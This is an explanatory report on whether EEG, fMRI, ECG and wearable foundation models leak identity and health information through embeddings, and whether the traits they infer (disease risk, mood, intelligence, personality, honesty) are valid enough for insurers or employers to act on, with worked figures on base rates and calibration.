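Someone who obtains embeddings can try to infer people's attributes without matching or naming anyone. Bajar and colleagues predicted sex from the brain-scan embeddings of people who were not in their classifier's training data. With embeddings from the most revealing model, balanced accuracy, which gives both sexes equal weight, was 91% in the larger group and 95% in the smaller one. AnatCL was the best model for matching scans but the worst for predicting sex, so a developer who tests embeddings only for matching could miss other disclosures.

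Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, also found that different tests of three EEG foundation models, BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT, gave different results. Matching by identity worked only when the attacker already had reference data from the same person. But decoders could recover information about the strength of different brainwave frequencies even for people absent from the decoders' training data. A decoder trained on one model's embeddings also worked on another model's after a simple conversion, though less well. Someone might try to predict a diagnosis from these frequency patterns, though the patterns are not themselves diagnoses.

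Membership inference exploits small differences between how a model handles recordings from its training set and how it handles other recordings. For example, a masked model may reconstruct recordings it was trained on more accurately, so an unusually low error suggests that the person's data was in the training set. An attacker with access to embeddings can instead measure how close a person's embedding is to those of known participants.

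Wang and colleagues tried both methods on four types of ECG model, each trained separately on five datasets. For two small datasets, the embeddings of contrastive models separated participants from non-participants perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. One of these datasets consisted of heart-failure patients, so knowing that someone was in it would reveal a diagnosis. For the dataset with the most recordings, the AUROC was about 0.69 for contrastive models and 0.52–0.58 for masked ones. The attack found 26–28% of participants in the contrastive models' training data at a threshold intended to flag only 1% of non-participants.

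These figures probably overstate how well the attack detects individuals. The non-participants came from other datasets, so the attack could have succeeded partly by recognising a different recording device or type of patient. Tai's membership tests on EEG embeddings gave a lower AUROC of 0.50–0.70, but they tested whether a person's data had been used to train the small classifier built on the embeddings, not whether it had been used in the original pretraining. None of these experiments tested Google's or Apple's large watch models.

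### How the number of candidates changes the risk

A matching system that looks accurate in a small study can be almost useless for searching a large population. If the false-match rate is f and the attacker searches N records, one of which belongs to the target, the expected number of false matches is:

expected false matches = f × (N − 1)

The last column shows how often a reported match would be right over many searches if f is 0.1% and the system detects the target's own record half the time, as the EEG system did with four seconds of data.

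| Records searched | Expected correct matches | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.049 | 91% |
| 126 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.05% |

An attacker searching the records of a million people gets about 1,000 wrong names and has an even chance of also getting the right one. If the attacker knows the target's employer, age and postcode, and only 50 records fit, a match from the same system is usually right. The match is more reliable because the personal details have already ruled out almost everyone else, although the signal is no more distinctive than before.

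The calculation assumes that the target is in the pool. An attacker who doesn't know this should be less confident in a match. The calculation also assumes that the false-match rate stays the same in the smaller pool, but people of similar age and sex may have more similar recordings than random strangers. The 91% is therefore better read as an illustration than a forecast.

Jwa and colleagues simulated the same problem for MRI scans from which software had removed the face. They started from the roughly 10% matching accuracy that Schwarz and colleagues found among 157 people. Accuracy fell to 0.03% when the candidates were the 865,000 adults aged 20 to 49 in the Pittsburgh area. Knowing that the person was a Black woman aged 25 to 29 cut the pool to about 6,500 and raised accuracy to 0.8%. If the attacker first rebuilt a plausible face on the scan, accuracy in that pool was 8.6%. The simulation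 used random numbers in place of facial features, so the decline in accuracy as the pool grows is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

Demographic details often accompany the recordings. Pernet and colleagues note that demographic fields in brain-imaging datasets are more likely than clinical scores to make a participant unique. *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection* cites an estimate that 15 demographic attributes are enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. A developer could therefore remove all identifying patterns from the signal and still publish an identifiable record.

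### Why an insurer or employer is a stronger attacker

Na and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an employer uses this combination of signals and personal details. Employees wear activity trackers in a wellness programme in return for cheaper health insurance, which gives the employer their names, demographic details and movement data. A healthcare organisation that has its own activity data on the same people then shares de-identified medical records with the employer. The employer could match the two datasets to attach employees' names to their medical records. The experiment behind this scenario used a public health survey.

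The employer has a list of candidates, named recordings to compare and a financial reason to look, whereas a stranger with the same medical records would have to guess who might be in them. The employer may also have recordings from many days, which reduce errors. In the EEG experiment, with the false-match rate still at 0.1%, the system rejected the right person only 16% of the time when it compared 16 seconds of data from the next session with two earlier sessions.

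De-identified wearable data can also pass to other companies. Device makers are very likely to share or sell their customers' data, according to *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy*. An insurer that runs its own tracker discount could in principle buy such data and try to identify its own customers in it. It would gain most if the purchased records contained information it lacked, such as a diagnosis or years of earlier recordings.

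An institution often would not need to re-identify anyone, because it could apply a model to the named recordings it already holds. Stronger anonymity in research datasets would not prevent this.

### What technical defences achieve

Removing the face from a structural scan makes the scan much harder to match to a photograph. Schwarz and colleagues found that it cut the match rate from 97% to between 3% and 10%, depending on the software. Most of the remaining matches came from scans in which part of the face had survived. Rebuilding an average face on the scans raised the rate to 28–38%. According to *FAIR human neuroscientific data sharing to advance AI driven research and applications*, blurring is a weaker defence because software can reconstruct blurred faces reasonably well but is much less successful when the face has been completely removed.

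However, face removal leaves the brain unchanged in the scan. In an earlier study that Bajar and colleagues cite, an attacker with another brain scan still matched 66–73% of people after face removal. Removing the face can also affect later scientific analysis of the scan, even when the research does not concern faces.

Reducing the detail of the activity data did little to prevent re-identification when demographic facts were also available. When Na and colleagues replaced the 20-minute totals with daily ones, the match rate fell from about 6% to 0.2% using activity alone, but only from 95% to 87% with demographic facts included. Withholding or broadening the demographic fields would have protected people much more than using daily totals did.

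Muhaimin and Nagarajan tried to remove personal patterns from EEG while keeping the information needed to tell which movement someone was imagining. Their method shifts each person's typical relationships between electrodes towards the group average, then does the same for how much those relationships vary. Among nine people, the best attack's accuracy at identifying them fell from 90.8% to 15.6%, where guessing would give 11.1%. Among 54 people, it fell to 9.9%, still about five times the 1.9% expected from guessing.

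The defence lowered accuracy in recognising imagined movements by 7.0 percentage points in the smaller group and 2.1 points in the larger one. The 2.1-point drop still matters because the larger group's task had only two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy in that group fell from 65.1% to 63.0%. In both groups the defence removed about a seventh of the accuracy above chance. A stronger attack might also recover more identifying information than the five the researchers tried.

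Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on which attacks someone has tried. It adds carefully measured random noise so that including or excluding one person has a limited effect on the outcome. For a training procedure M, any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results S, the condition is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

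In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 4, a result can be up to about 55 times as likely with a given person's data as without them, ignoring δ. With ε = 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times. Real attacks may achieve much less than these limits allow, but the formal guarantee is weak. Developers also have to apply the guarantee to all of a person's data together. If they protect each ten-second window separately, someone who contributed a thousand windows gets much less protection than the stated ε suggests.

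Tai tested differentially private training at ε = 4 and ε = 8. The classifier remained useful at both settings, but the embeddings revealed essentially as much about brainwave frequencies as before. This is unsurprising because the noise was added while training the small classifier, and the encoder that produces the embeddings stayed frozen. Adding noise to the embeddings themselves reduced identity matching, but the frequency information remained readable even at high noise levels.

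Private pretraining would be a better test of the method, but it would address only part of the problem. It could make it hard to tell whether the model was trained on Anna's old recordings. The finished model could still produce a revealing embedding from her next recording, because the privacy guarantee covers only the training data.

Federated training has a similar limit. Hospitals keep their recordings and send only model updates to a central system, so there is no single large archive to steal. Pernet and colleagues warn that the shared updates and outputs can still leak information. The trained model can also make the same kinds of inference as one trained on a central archive.

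Controlled access limits who can use the data without altering them. Jwa and colleagues describe arrangements in which researchers must prove their credentials and sign an agreement not to re-identify participants. This does not reduce accuracy, but it slows research and depends on enforcement. It can keep scans from an insurer, but it does not protect against an organisation that collected the recordings itself.

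### When the need for a second recording protects people

Pernet and colleagues argue that the practical risk of re-identification from most brain data is very low because even a distinctive scan cannot identify someone unless an attacker has named data to compare it with. There are no large public databases of named brain scans or EEG recordings, although named data from a few well-known individuals is public. Hospitals hold named scans but restrict and monitor access to them.

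The argument is convincing when the attacker is a stranger who downloads fMRI or EEG data with few accompanying details, from people with no unusual anatomy. It is also fairly reassuring about employers identifying people from brain scans, since few employers have reason to own an MRI archive. It fails for intact structural scans, because they include the face and photographs to match it against are easy to find. The panel also excluded people with visible abnormalities of the skull or brain, whom an informed attacker could recognise much more easily.

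Wearables are the most worrying case for insurance and employment. Many people own a smartwatch, and a wellness programme can supply the named recording an attacker needs to identify someone in an anonymous dataset. But the best evidence on coarse activity data shows that matching works poorly without demographic details, and the strong results for detailed movement data may not apply to hourly summaries. How much an insurer could learn by matching would depend on how detailed its data was, how many people were in the pool and whether its customers were in the other dataset.

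This protection could also weaken if employers began using EEG headsets for logins, because that would create the named reference recordings that are now scarce. Fallahi and colleagues recommend updating each user's stored EEG regularly, because matching gets worse as recordings age. Regular updates would make logins more reliable, but they would also keep the employer's recordings recent enough to match against other datasets.

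## Whether the inferred traits are valid

Whether an insurer or employer can rely on a score computed from someone's recording depends mainly on the trait being scored. Experts can see sleep stages and seizures in an EEG recording, and models can learn to find both. There is only weak evidence that models can infer conscientiousness or honesty, which nobody can see in an EEG.

### Reliability, accuracy and what a score adds

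A score is reliable if it stays consistent when nothing relevant has changed. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high is reliable but wrong. Brain and body recordings are often consistent enough for researchers to match two sessions from the same person, but a depression score computed from each session could be wrong both times.

Poor reliability does limit accuracy. Under the standard model of measurement error, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is:

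r_observed = r_true × √(R_score × R_trait)

R_score is the reliability of the model's score, and R_trait is the reliability of the test that measures the trait. Both range from 0 to 1. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, researchers should expect a measured correlation of only about 0.35.

Predictive accuracy is how closely the scores match the labels of people whose data was not used in training. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the trait it is named after rather than something correlated with that trait. An accurate score can still lack construct validity. For example, a depression score from a watch might mostly reflect poor sleep, unemployment or medication. Google's results for SensorFM give some reason to suspect this. The model's embeddings identified people who took medication for depression or anxiety (AUROC 0.82) better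 than they identified people with high scores on a depression survey (0.73), although the two groups of respondents were not the same.

Incremental validity is what a score adds to information that an institution already has or could easily get. For the depression survey, SensorFM's AUROC was about 0.07 higher than that of a prediction from age, sex, BMI and race alone. The watch data could not have predicted the label better than the survey itself, because the label was determined by a person's answers to the survey's eight questions. Such a score is therefore most useful when people decline to answer or the institution does not trust their answers.

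### How confounds inflate a score

A confound is a difference, other than the trait itself, between people who have the trait and people who don't. A model can do well in a test by detecting the confound, then fail where the confound is absent.

Test scores can be misleadingly high when the same person's recordings appear in both the training and the test data. This probably explains why an earlier evaluation, which had recordings from the same people in both sets, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 in detecting chronic stress from 70 EEG recordings of 17 people. That was the best of four random splits, and the worst gave 0.67. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, kept each person's recordings in one set only. Three foundation models and five simpler methods then scored between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than guessing. Fourteen of the 17 people had the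 same stress label in all their recordings, so a model that recognised the person could give the right answer without detecting stress.

Keeping people separate does not remove the problem entirely, because in a group of 17, a stable personal feature of the EEG may happen to be more common among the stressed people. Lin and colleagues found that differences between people accounted for 13 to 89 times as much of the variation in the embeddings as they would in random numbers, and fine-tuning increased this share. Removing the parts of the embeddings that identified people made the models 6 to 12 percentage points better at detecting conditions that change within a person, such as doing mental arithmetic.

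Recording site is another confound. If a memory clinic supplied 90% of the dementia recordings in a dataset and a university laboratory supplied 90% of the healthy ones, a model that only recognised the laboratory's equipment would be right 90% of the time. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested how much information about a recording's source EEG embeddings contain. For each of five foundation models, a simple classifier perfectly distinguished the recordings of a Korean hospital from those of a Western dataset. The two sets of recordings differed in equipment, data preparation and patients, so the experiment cannot show which difference the classifier detected. Any of these differences could inflate a diagnosis score if patients and healthy people came from different places.

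Head motion is the best-known confound in fMRI. *Spurious but systematic correlations in functional connectivity MRI networks arise from subject motion* (Power, Barnes and colleagues, 2012) found that movement strengthens many of the measured correlations between nearby brain regions and weakens many between distant ones. If people with ADHD move more in the scanner, a model can seem to detect ADHD when it is detecting movement. Eye movements are a similar confound in EEG. Kontras and Osselaer tested models on recordings of people imagining movements, in which an on-screen cue can draw the gaze. The models no longer reliably beat chance once they filtered the signal and discarded the first second after each cue.

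A model trained to detect an illness may instead learn to detect the medication for it, since both can distinguish patients from healthy volunteers equally well. Benzodiazepines, for example, strengthen fast EEG rhythms, so a model trained on anxious patients who take them and healthy volunteers who don't may identify the patients by those rhythms. It would then miss untreated patients and flag people who take the drug for another reason.

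### Sleep stages and seizures

Sleep stages and seizures have the best construct validity of the common targets because experts define them largely by what they see in the recording. A technician scores a night's sleep by applying written rules to EEG, eye and muscle signals, and a model learns to reproduce those scores.

Researchers usually measure success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

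κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of segments on which the model and the expert agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of segments and would agree on 30% by chance, κ is 0.71.

Kontras and Osselaer tested sleep staging on 15 datasets with about 15,800 patients. The best model's agreement with human scorers (κ) ranged from 0.62 on the hardest dataset to 0.85 on the easiest. The meta-analysis *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) put agreement between human scorers at about 0.76. The best models are therefore close to human performance on some datasets and clearly below it on others. On one dataset, the models staged individual segments of sleep well but poorly estimated how long people took to enter REM sleep, which doctors use in diagnosing excessive sleepiness.

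The evidence on seizure detection seems contradictory. Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2026) compared models on 36 EEG tasks and 94 datasets for Meta. Their paper, *NeuralBench*, lists seizure detection among the tasks on which performance is close to its ceiling. But when Kontras and Osselaer tested models on seven datasets with about 9,000 seizures, most did little better than an untrained network with random weights. The untrained network scored 0.44 on a measure that rewards detecting whole seizures with few false alarms, and the best two models, NeuroLM and REVE, scored 0.55.

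Banville and colleagues fine-tuned whole models and scored how well they classified short windows of EEG from one dataset of 23 patients. Kontras and Osselaer kept the models frozen and compared the number of seizures detected with the number of false alarms per hour. Because seizures take up so little of a recording, a model can classify windows well and still raise too many false alarms for clinical use.

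Results from one hospital also transfer poorly to another. When Kontras and Osselaer trained the classifier without labels from the test dataset, every model lost between a quarter and almost half of its score. None did as well as the untrained network whose classifier was trained with local labels. A hospital should therefore test a seizure detector on its own patients before relying on it. If it does, there is good reason to use these models to help experts find seizures and score sleep. The evidence does not support inferring someone's future ability to work from either measurement.

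### Whether pretraining improves EEG predictions

Developers often cite pretraining on thousands of hours of EEG as a reason to trust a model's predictions. Several large benchmarks have tested whether this pretraining helps, and their results partly conflict.

*EEG Foundation Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 foundation models with seven conventional methods on 13 datasets. It tested the models both on new people and on new data from people who had supplied a few labelled examples. EEGNet, a conventional network with only about 2,000 parameters, ranked first most often. Larger foundation models did not reliably outperform smaller ones, and most foundation models did worse with a frozen encoder than with full fine-tuning.

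By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that larger models and those pretrained on more datasets ranked higher on OmniEEG-Bench, which has 58 tasks from 54 datasets. They compared only ten models, and publication date predicted rank better than size did. Newer models tend to be larger, but they also have better designs, so the comparison cannot show how much size itself contributed.

In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 30 foundation models and 25 conventional ones on 57 tasks. They found no consistent advantage for larger models, and the middle-sized version of REVE beat the largest one. When they increased the pretraining data for the same REVE architecture from 600 to 30,000 hours, average performance after fine-tuning rose by 4.2 percentage points on new people and 6.7 points on people already in the training data. The amount of data therefore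 seems to matter more than model size, though a 50-fold increase produced only a modest improvement.

Chen and colleagues also found that foundation models beat conventional ones on most tasks, but Liu and colleagues did not. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues' earlier comparison did not include REVE, which was among the strongest models in Chen and colleagues' comparison. REVE also ranked first on the tasks Banville and colleagues used, but foundation models led by only a small margin, and a conventional network with 150,000 parameters performed nearly as well as models hundreds of times its size.

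Pretraining helped least when labels were scarce, which is when it is supposed to be most useful. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on only 2% of the available labels, pretrained models beat identical models without pretraining by an average of 0.4 percentage points. With all the labels, the gap was 8.2 points. A pretrained EEG model may therefore not make up for the missing data when an employer has labels for only a few workers.

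*Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski, 2026) tested what pretraining adds to the features engineers have calculated from EEG for decades, such as the strength of each rhythm and how signals at different electrodes vary together. The study compared 23 pretrained encoders with untrained copies on 34 datasets, keeping the encoders frozen. Pretraining raised κ by 0.070 on average. The gain was largest for sleep staging, where κ rose from 0.27 to 0.43, and was also substantial for clinical tasks. But when both versions also received the traditional features, the average gain fell to 0.002.

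A further experiment, by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues, suggests why. They scrambled EEG recordings to remove the waveforms and the timing of events while keeping the strength of each rhythm and the relationships between electrodes. A model pretrained on the scrambled data did as well on real EEG as one pretrained on the original recordings (average κ of 0.349 and 0.347, respectively). Pretraining of this kind therefore seems to teach models mostly what the traditional features already measure, which is enough for sleep staging but not for tasks that depend on the exact timing of brain responses.

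Zare similarly compared embeddings from pretrained REVE, embeddings from an untrained copy and hand-designed features on medical tasks. The table shows the AUROCs. In the seizure test, Zare used a more flexible classifier for the hand-designed features than for REVE. With the same simple classifier as REVE, their AUROC was only 0.715.

| Task | Data | Pretrained REVE | Untrained REVE | Best hand-designed features |
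|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure | 23 children with epilepsy | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.739 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 59 people | 0.767 | 0.574 | 0.671 |
| Healthy, mild impairment or dementia | 1,187 Korean recordings | 0.570 | 0.667 | 0.736 |

In the Korean data, REVE worked better with random weights than with pretrained ones. This can happen because an untrained network still turns a recording into many different numbers, and a classifier can pick out the useful ones. The comparison may also have been somewhat unfair to pretrained REVE, because Zare rescaled the recordings in the other two tasks but not the Korean ones. Even so, all five foundation models did worse than the hand-designed features on the Korean data. In the two tasks where REVE did best, its lead over the best hand-designed features could have been due to chance.

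Some comparisons are more favourable to foundation models. On seizure recordings from Siena, Italy, *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* found that the average AUROC of four frozen foundation models was 16.3% higher, in relative terms, than the average for conventional networks. The figure does not compare them with the best conventional network. Seizure results also depend on the choice of comparison. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) concerns the same recordings of children as Zare's seizure test and, as its title states, finds that apparent gains from adapting models disappear when the comparison uses pretrained encoders and matched probes.

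When a vendor advertises an EEG foundation model, an institution should therefore ask for a comparison with simple features on the same people and a test at a site that supplied no training data. The model's size and the hours of EEG used to train it are poor substitutes for either.

### Disease and mortality risk

Disease is harder to infer than a sleep stage because the diagnosis comes from outside the recording. But researchers can check predictions against fairly reliable labels, since doctors can confirm many diagnoses independently and deaths are rarely disputed.

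SleepFM has some of the strongest results. Thapa and colleagues linked overnight recordings to medical records and tested predictions for more than 1,000 conditions. They measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model assigns the higher risk to the one who becomes ill sooner. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. SleepFM scored at least 0.75 for 130 conditions after a correction for the number of tests.

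| Outcome | SleepFM's C-index |
|---|---|
| Dementia | 0.85 |
| Death from any cause | 0.84 |
| Heart attack | 0.81 |
| Heart failure | 0.80 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.79 |
| Stroke | 0.78 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.78 |

Age alone predicts dementia and death quite well, so these figures do not show how much the sleep recording contributes. But Thapa and colleagues also compared SleepFM with a network that received only demographic data, and SleepFM did better. It also predicted well in the Sleep Heart Health Study, whose recordings they had kept out of pretraining. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most models in the field.

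The main group of patients had gone to a sleep clinic, usually because a doctor suspected a problem. They were probably less healthy than typical insurance applicants, and a model that ranks them well may rank healthy applicants less well. Some of the predictions may also reflect existing but undiagnosed disease. Detecting such disease early would help a doctor, but an insurer would find it harder to tell whether the model had predicted a future illness or detected a current one.

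The comparison group also matters for diagnosis. Kontras and Osselaer found that EEG embeddings could separate people with sleep apnoea from healthy people, but less well from a group that included people who snored or had mood disorders. A screening programme would test many such people. Sleep apnoea is a breathing disorder, so airflow and blood oxygen are more direct evidence of it than brain activity.

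Brain age is a popular but weaker indicator. Researchers train a model to estimate age from the EEG of healthy people, then interpret an estimate above someone's actual age as a sign that their brain is ageing quickly. In a test by Kontras and Osselaer, the gap between estimated and actual age separated cognitively impaired people from healthy people of the same age with an AUROC of at most 0.592. Models that estimated age more accurately were not necessarily better at this. If a model estimates that someone's brain is five years older than they are, the estimate may just be inaccurate.

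The accuracy of models trained on wearable data varies by condition. Apple's model detected pregnancy well, which is plausible because pregnancy changes heart rate, sleep and movement. SensorFM, however, predicted pre-diabetes less accurately than demographic data alone. Predictions of high blood pressure also have to be judged against a cuff reading, which measures blood pressure directly and takes a minute.

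The evidence supports using overnight sleep recordings to rank groups of patients by risk for some diseases, although a high rank is not a diagnosis, and using wearables to suggest that someone should have a proper test. An insurer would also need evidence that, for example, about 20 of every 100 of its own applicants with a predicted risk of 20% develop the disease, which neither a C-index nor an AUROC provides.

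### Mood, stress and fatigue

No blood test or brain scan can settle whether someone has depression, so models learn to predict questionnaire answers or a clinician's judgement, both of which vary. SensorFM predicted depression survey results better than demographic facts did, which suggests that watch data contain some information about mood, but far too little to decide whether a particular person is depressed.

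EEG has not done better in large samples. In *NeuralBench*, models did poorly at predicting a general score for psychiatric symptoms from recordings of 2,820 people, although they predicted age and sex well from the same collection. This contrast raises doubts about construct validity, because if older people or women in a training set have higher symptom scores, a model can produce a plausible mood score by detecting age or sex.

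Smaller studies often report much better results, but the depression task in *NeuralBench* has only 64 people, and the stress result of 0.90 came from 17. With so few people, a single recognisable individual can change the accuracy by several percentage points. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened the information about a condition only where earlier research had established a signal shared across people, as for Alzheimer's disease and mental arithmetic. They found no strengthening for chronic stress or sleep deprivation.

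Fatigue seems an easier target because drowsiness changes EEG rhythms and sleep onset can be measured, but the validity of the inference depends largely on the label. The fatigue dataset used by Liu and colleagues has 21 people, and its label is the share of time their eyelids were closed. An EEG model trained on it learns to estimate eyelid closure, which a dashboard camera could observe directly. CBraMod did well on most of the tasks in Liu and colleagues' study but had the largest error of all the methods when estimating fatigue in new people.

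A relevant test of the haulage company's EEG headsets would follow drivers at work and compare their fatigue scores with their lapses in attention or driving errors. It would also check whether adding the headset improves predictions based on hours driven, time of day and a camera. Without such evidence, a fatigue score could reasonably prompt a warning or a break, but it is not a sound basis for dismissing someone. Current mood and stress scores are also not a sound basis for refusing insurance or a job.

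### Intelligence

Cognitive ability is easier to study than mood because standardised tests measure it fairly reliably. For years, small brain-imaging studies reported strong links between brain features and test scores. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) checked such links using three large datasets totalling about 50,000 people. They correlated individual brain features, such as the thickness of one area or the connection between two, with cognitive and psychological measures.

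The typical correlation was 0.01, and only the largest 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated in a separate sample was 0.16, which accounts for about 2.6% of the variation between people. Small studies had found larger effects partly by chance. In a sample of 25 people, only a large correlation is statistically significant, so published findings tended to be overestimates.

Critics replied that nobody would try to predict intelligence from a single brain feature. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argued that models combining many features find much larger effects, which researchers can often replicate with hundreds of people instead of thousands. Marek and colleagues had also found that combining features worked better. Ooi and colleagues found that lengthening scans, up to about 20 minutes, improved predictions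 about as much as scanning more people did.

These replies are convincing about research methods, but a replicable result can still be too weak for decisions about individuals. The fMRI model pretrained on the Open-fMIND collection reached a correlation of 0.415 with measured cognitive ability, and most of that correlation did not depend on pretraining. The smaller version of BrainLM did far worse than a simple method using raw connectivity.

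A correlation of 0.415 leaves a great deal of uncertainty about any one person. The typical size of the remaining error is:

error = SD × √(1 − r²)

On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation (SD) of test scores is 15 points, the typical error would be about 13.6 points. An employer who ignored the scan and guessed that every applicant had average intelligence would have a typical error of 15 points.

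A reasoning test measures cognitive ability directly, takes less time than an fMRI scan and costs very little. Part of the correlation between fMRI data and measured intelligence may also come from head motion, education or family income rather than cognitive ability. fMRI can help scientists study intelligence across large groups, but it has no evident value for selecting individual employees or patients.

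### Personality, emotion and honesty

Personality labels usually come from self-report questionnaires. In *Resting-state functional brain connectivity best predicts the personality dimension of openness to experience*, Dubois, Galdi and colleagues (2018) tried to predict five personality traits from an hour of fMRI data for each of 884 young adults. They compared several ways of cleaning and analysing the data, and removed the effects of age, sex and fluid intelligence.

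In one study, researchers could reliably predict only one personality trait, openness, from brain scans. The correlation was 0.24, and the predictions explained 2.4% of the variation in people's questionnaire answers. The results for conscientiousness, the trait employers usually care about most, were not statistically significant, nor were those for extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A developer might find a stronger signal with better models or more people. Until one does so in people outside the training data, there is little reason to treat a personality score from a brain scan as valid.

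The labels in emotion datasets can make a model's accuracy hard to interpret. In SEED, a widely used EEG dataset, 15 people watched film clips that the researchers had chosen as positive, neutral or negative. A model that classifies the recordings correctly may have detected a feeling or the brain's response to the pictures and sound of those particular clips. Neither would show that the model could detect how someone feels in a job interview. Lu and colleagues list arousal (how calm or excited someone is) among the hardest tasks in their benchmark when models are tested on new people. Lin and colleagues note that some emotion benchmarks still allow the same person to appear in both the training and test data.

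*Emotion fingerprints or emotion populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 studies in which researchers induced emotions in the laboratory and measured heart rate, sweating and other bodily signals. It did not find a distinct bodily pattern for each emotion, and responses within a single category, such as anger, varied greatly. A wearable may detect that someone's body is agitated, but it cannot reliably show whether the cause is anger, fear, excitement or climbing stairs. An employer should therefore not treat its output as a reading of an applicant's feelings.

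Lie detection has a longer record of testing. The polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The US National Research Council (2003), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, concluded that tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth well above chance but far from perfectly. It judged the method too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees in federal agencies. The basic difficulty is construct validity, because an honest person who fears being disbelieved can respond like a liar.

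People can also fool brain scans. In *Lying in the scanner* (2011), Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues used fMRI to detect when volunteers were concealing something they knew. Accuracy was 100% when the volunteers cooperated, but fell to 33% when they used a simple trick, making tiny hidden movements in response to some of the irrelevant items. Volunteers have little at stake, while a job applicant or insurance claimant has a strong reason to learn the trick.

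Foundation models have not changed the evidence on lie detection. None of the 36 tasks in *NeuralBench* involves deception, and good performance on sleep or seizure tasks is not evidence that a model can detect lies. To show that it can, a developer would need to test it on people who had real reasons to lie, including some who were trying to beat the test, and establish independently whether each person lied. Without such a test, an institution has no valid basis for treating a score from a headset, watch or scanner as evidence that someone is dishonest.

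## What errors follow when a score decides

Research on these models mostly measures how well they rank a group of people. An insurer or employer has to turn that ranking into a yes or no for each applicant, and even a valid score can then be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### Rare conditions and false alarms

Suppose an insurer screens 1,000 applicants for a condition that 5% of them have. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, which means it flags 80% of people with the condition, and a specificity of 80%, which means it clears 80% of people without it. It flags 40 of the 50 applicants who have the condition and 190 of the 950 who don't. The insurer sees 230 flags, of which about 17% are right. In general:

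share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Here p is the prevalence, the share of people who have the condition. The same test gives very different results as p changes.

| Prevalence | Correct flags per 1,000 people | False flags per 1,000 people | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
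| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |

A developer who tests a model on equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers gets the result in the last row, but an insurer screening the general public for an uncommon disease gets results closer to those in the first two rows.

The flag is still informative, because it raises the estimated chance that a person has the condition from 5% to 17%. A doctor could reasonably respond with a better test, although 190 people would have unnecessary appointments. If the insurer refuses everyone with a flag, 190 people lose cover because of a condition they do not have.

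Many of the models do worse than this hypothetical test. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in people with and without the condition, 80% sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88. The SensorFM depression probe has an AUROC of 0.726, so under the same assumption it would reach only about 66% on both. At 5% prevalence, about 9% of the people it flagged would have depression.

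### What a correlation of 0.3 means for one person

For traits that vary by degree, such as cognitive ability, researchers usually report a correlation. Suppose a score correlates at 0.3 with a trait, and an employer uses it to judge whether an applicant is in the upper or lower half. If the score and the trait are jointly normal, the chance of putting the applicant in the correct half is:

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

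With r = 0.3, P is about 60%, and a coin toss would give 50%.

The formula comes from geometry. On a standard scale, the trait equals r times the score plus an independent random part. If you plot the score against the random part, people scatter evenly in every direction around the centre. One line through the centre separates high scores from low ones, and another separates high trait values from low ones. When r is 0, the lines cross at right angles, and half of the people are either high on both the score and the trait or low on both. As r rises, the second line turns towards the first by an angle of arcsin(r), and that share grows.

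With the correlation of 0.24 for openness, an employer would judge 58% of applicants correctly, and with the 0.415 for cognitive ability, 64%. To judge 80% correctly, the employer would need a correlation of about 0.81.

An employer might still find a correlation of 0.3 worthwhile. If it hired the higher-scoring half of its applicants, those hires would average 0.24 standard deviations above the whole pool on the trait, or 3.6 points on an IQ scale. That could be valuable over thousands of hires, even with two in five applicants placed in the wrong half. But that average gain goes to the employer and does not reduce the harm to any applicant who is misjudged.

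### Calibration and thresholds

A score is calibrated if its stated risks match how often the condition occurs. Halving every calibrated score would make the stated risks too low but leave the AUROC unchanged.

A score can also lose its calibration when it is used on a new population. The Fitbit wearer in the earlier example had a depression score of 0.40. Suppose this score was calibrated for the survey respondents, 29% of whom counted as depressed. If only 5% of job applicants counted as depressed, and they were otherwise similar to the respondents, the same recording would imply a risk of about 8%. An employer who read 0.40 as 40% would overstate her risk fivefold.

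Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more cases. If scores on the insurer's test follow the normal curves described above, a cut-off that clears 99% of healthy applicants produces about 10 false alarms per 1,000 people instead of 190, but catches only 13 of the 50 people with the condition.

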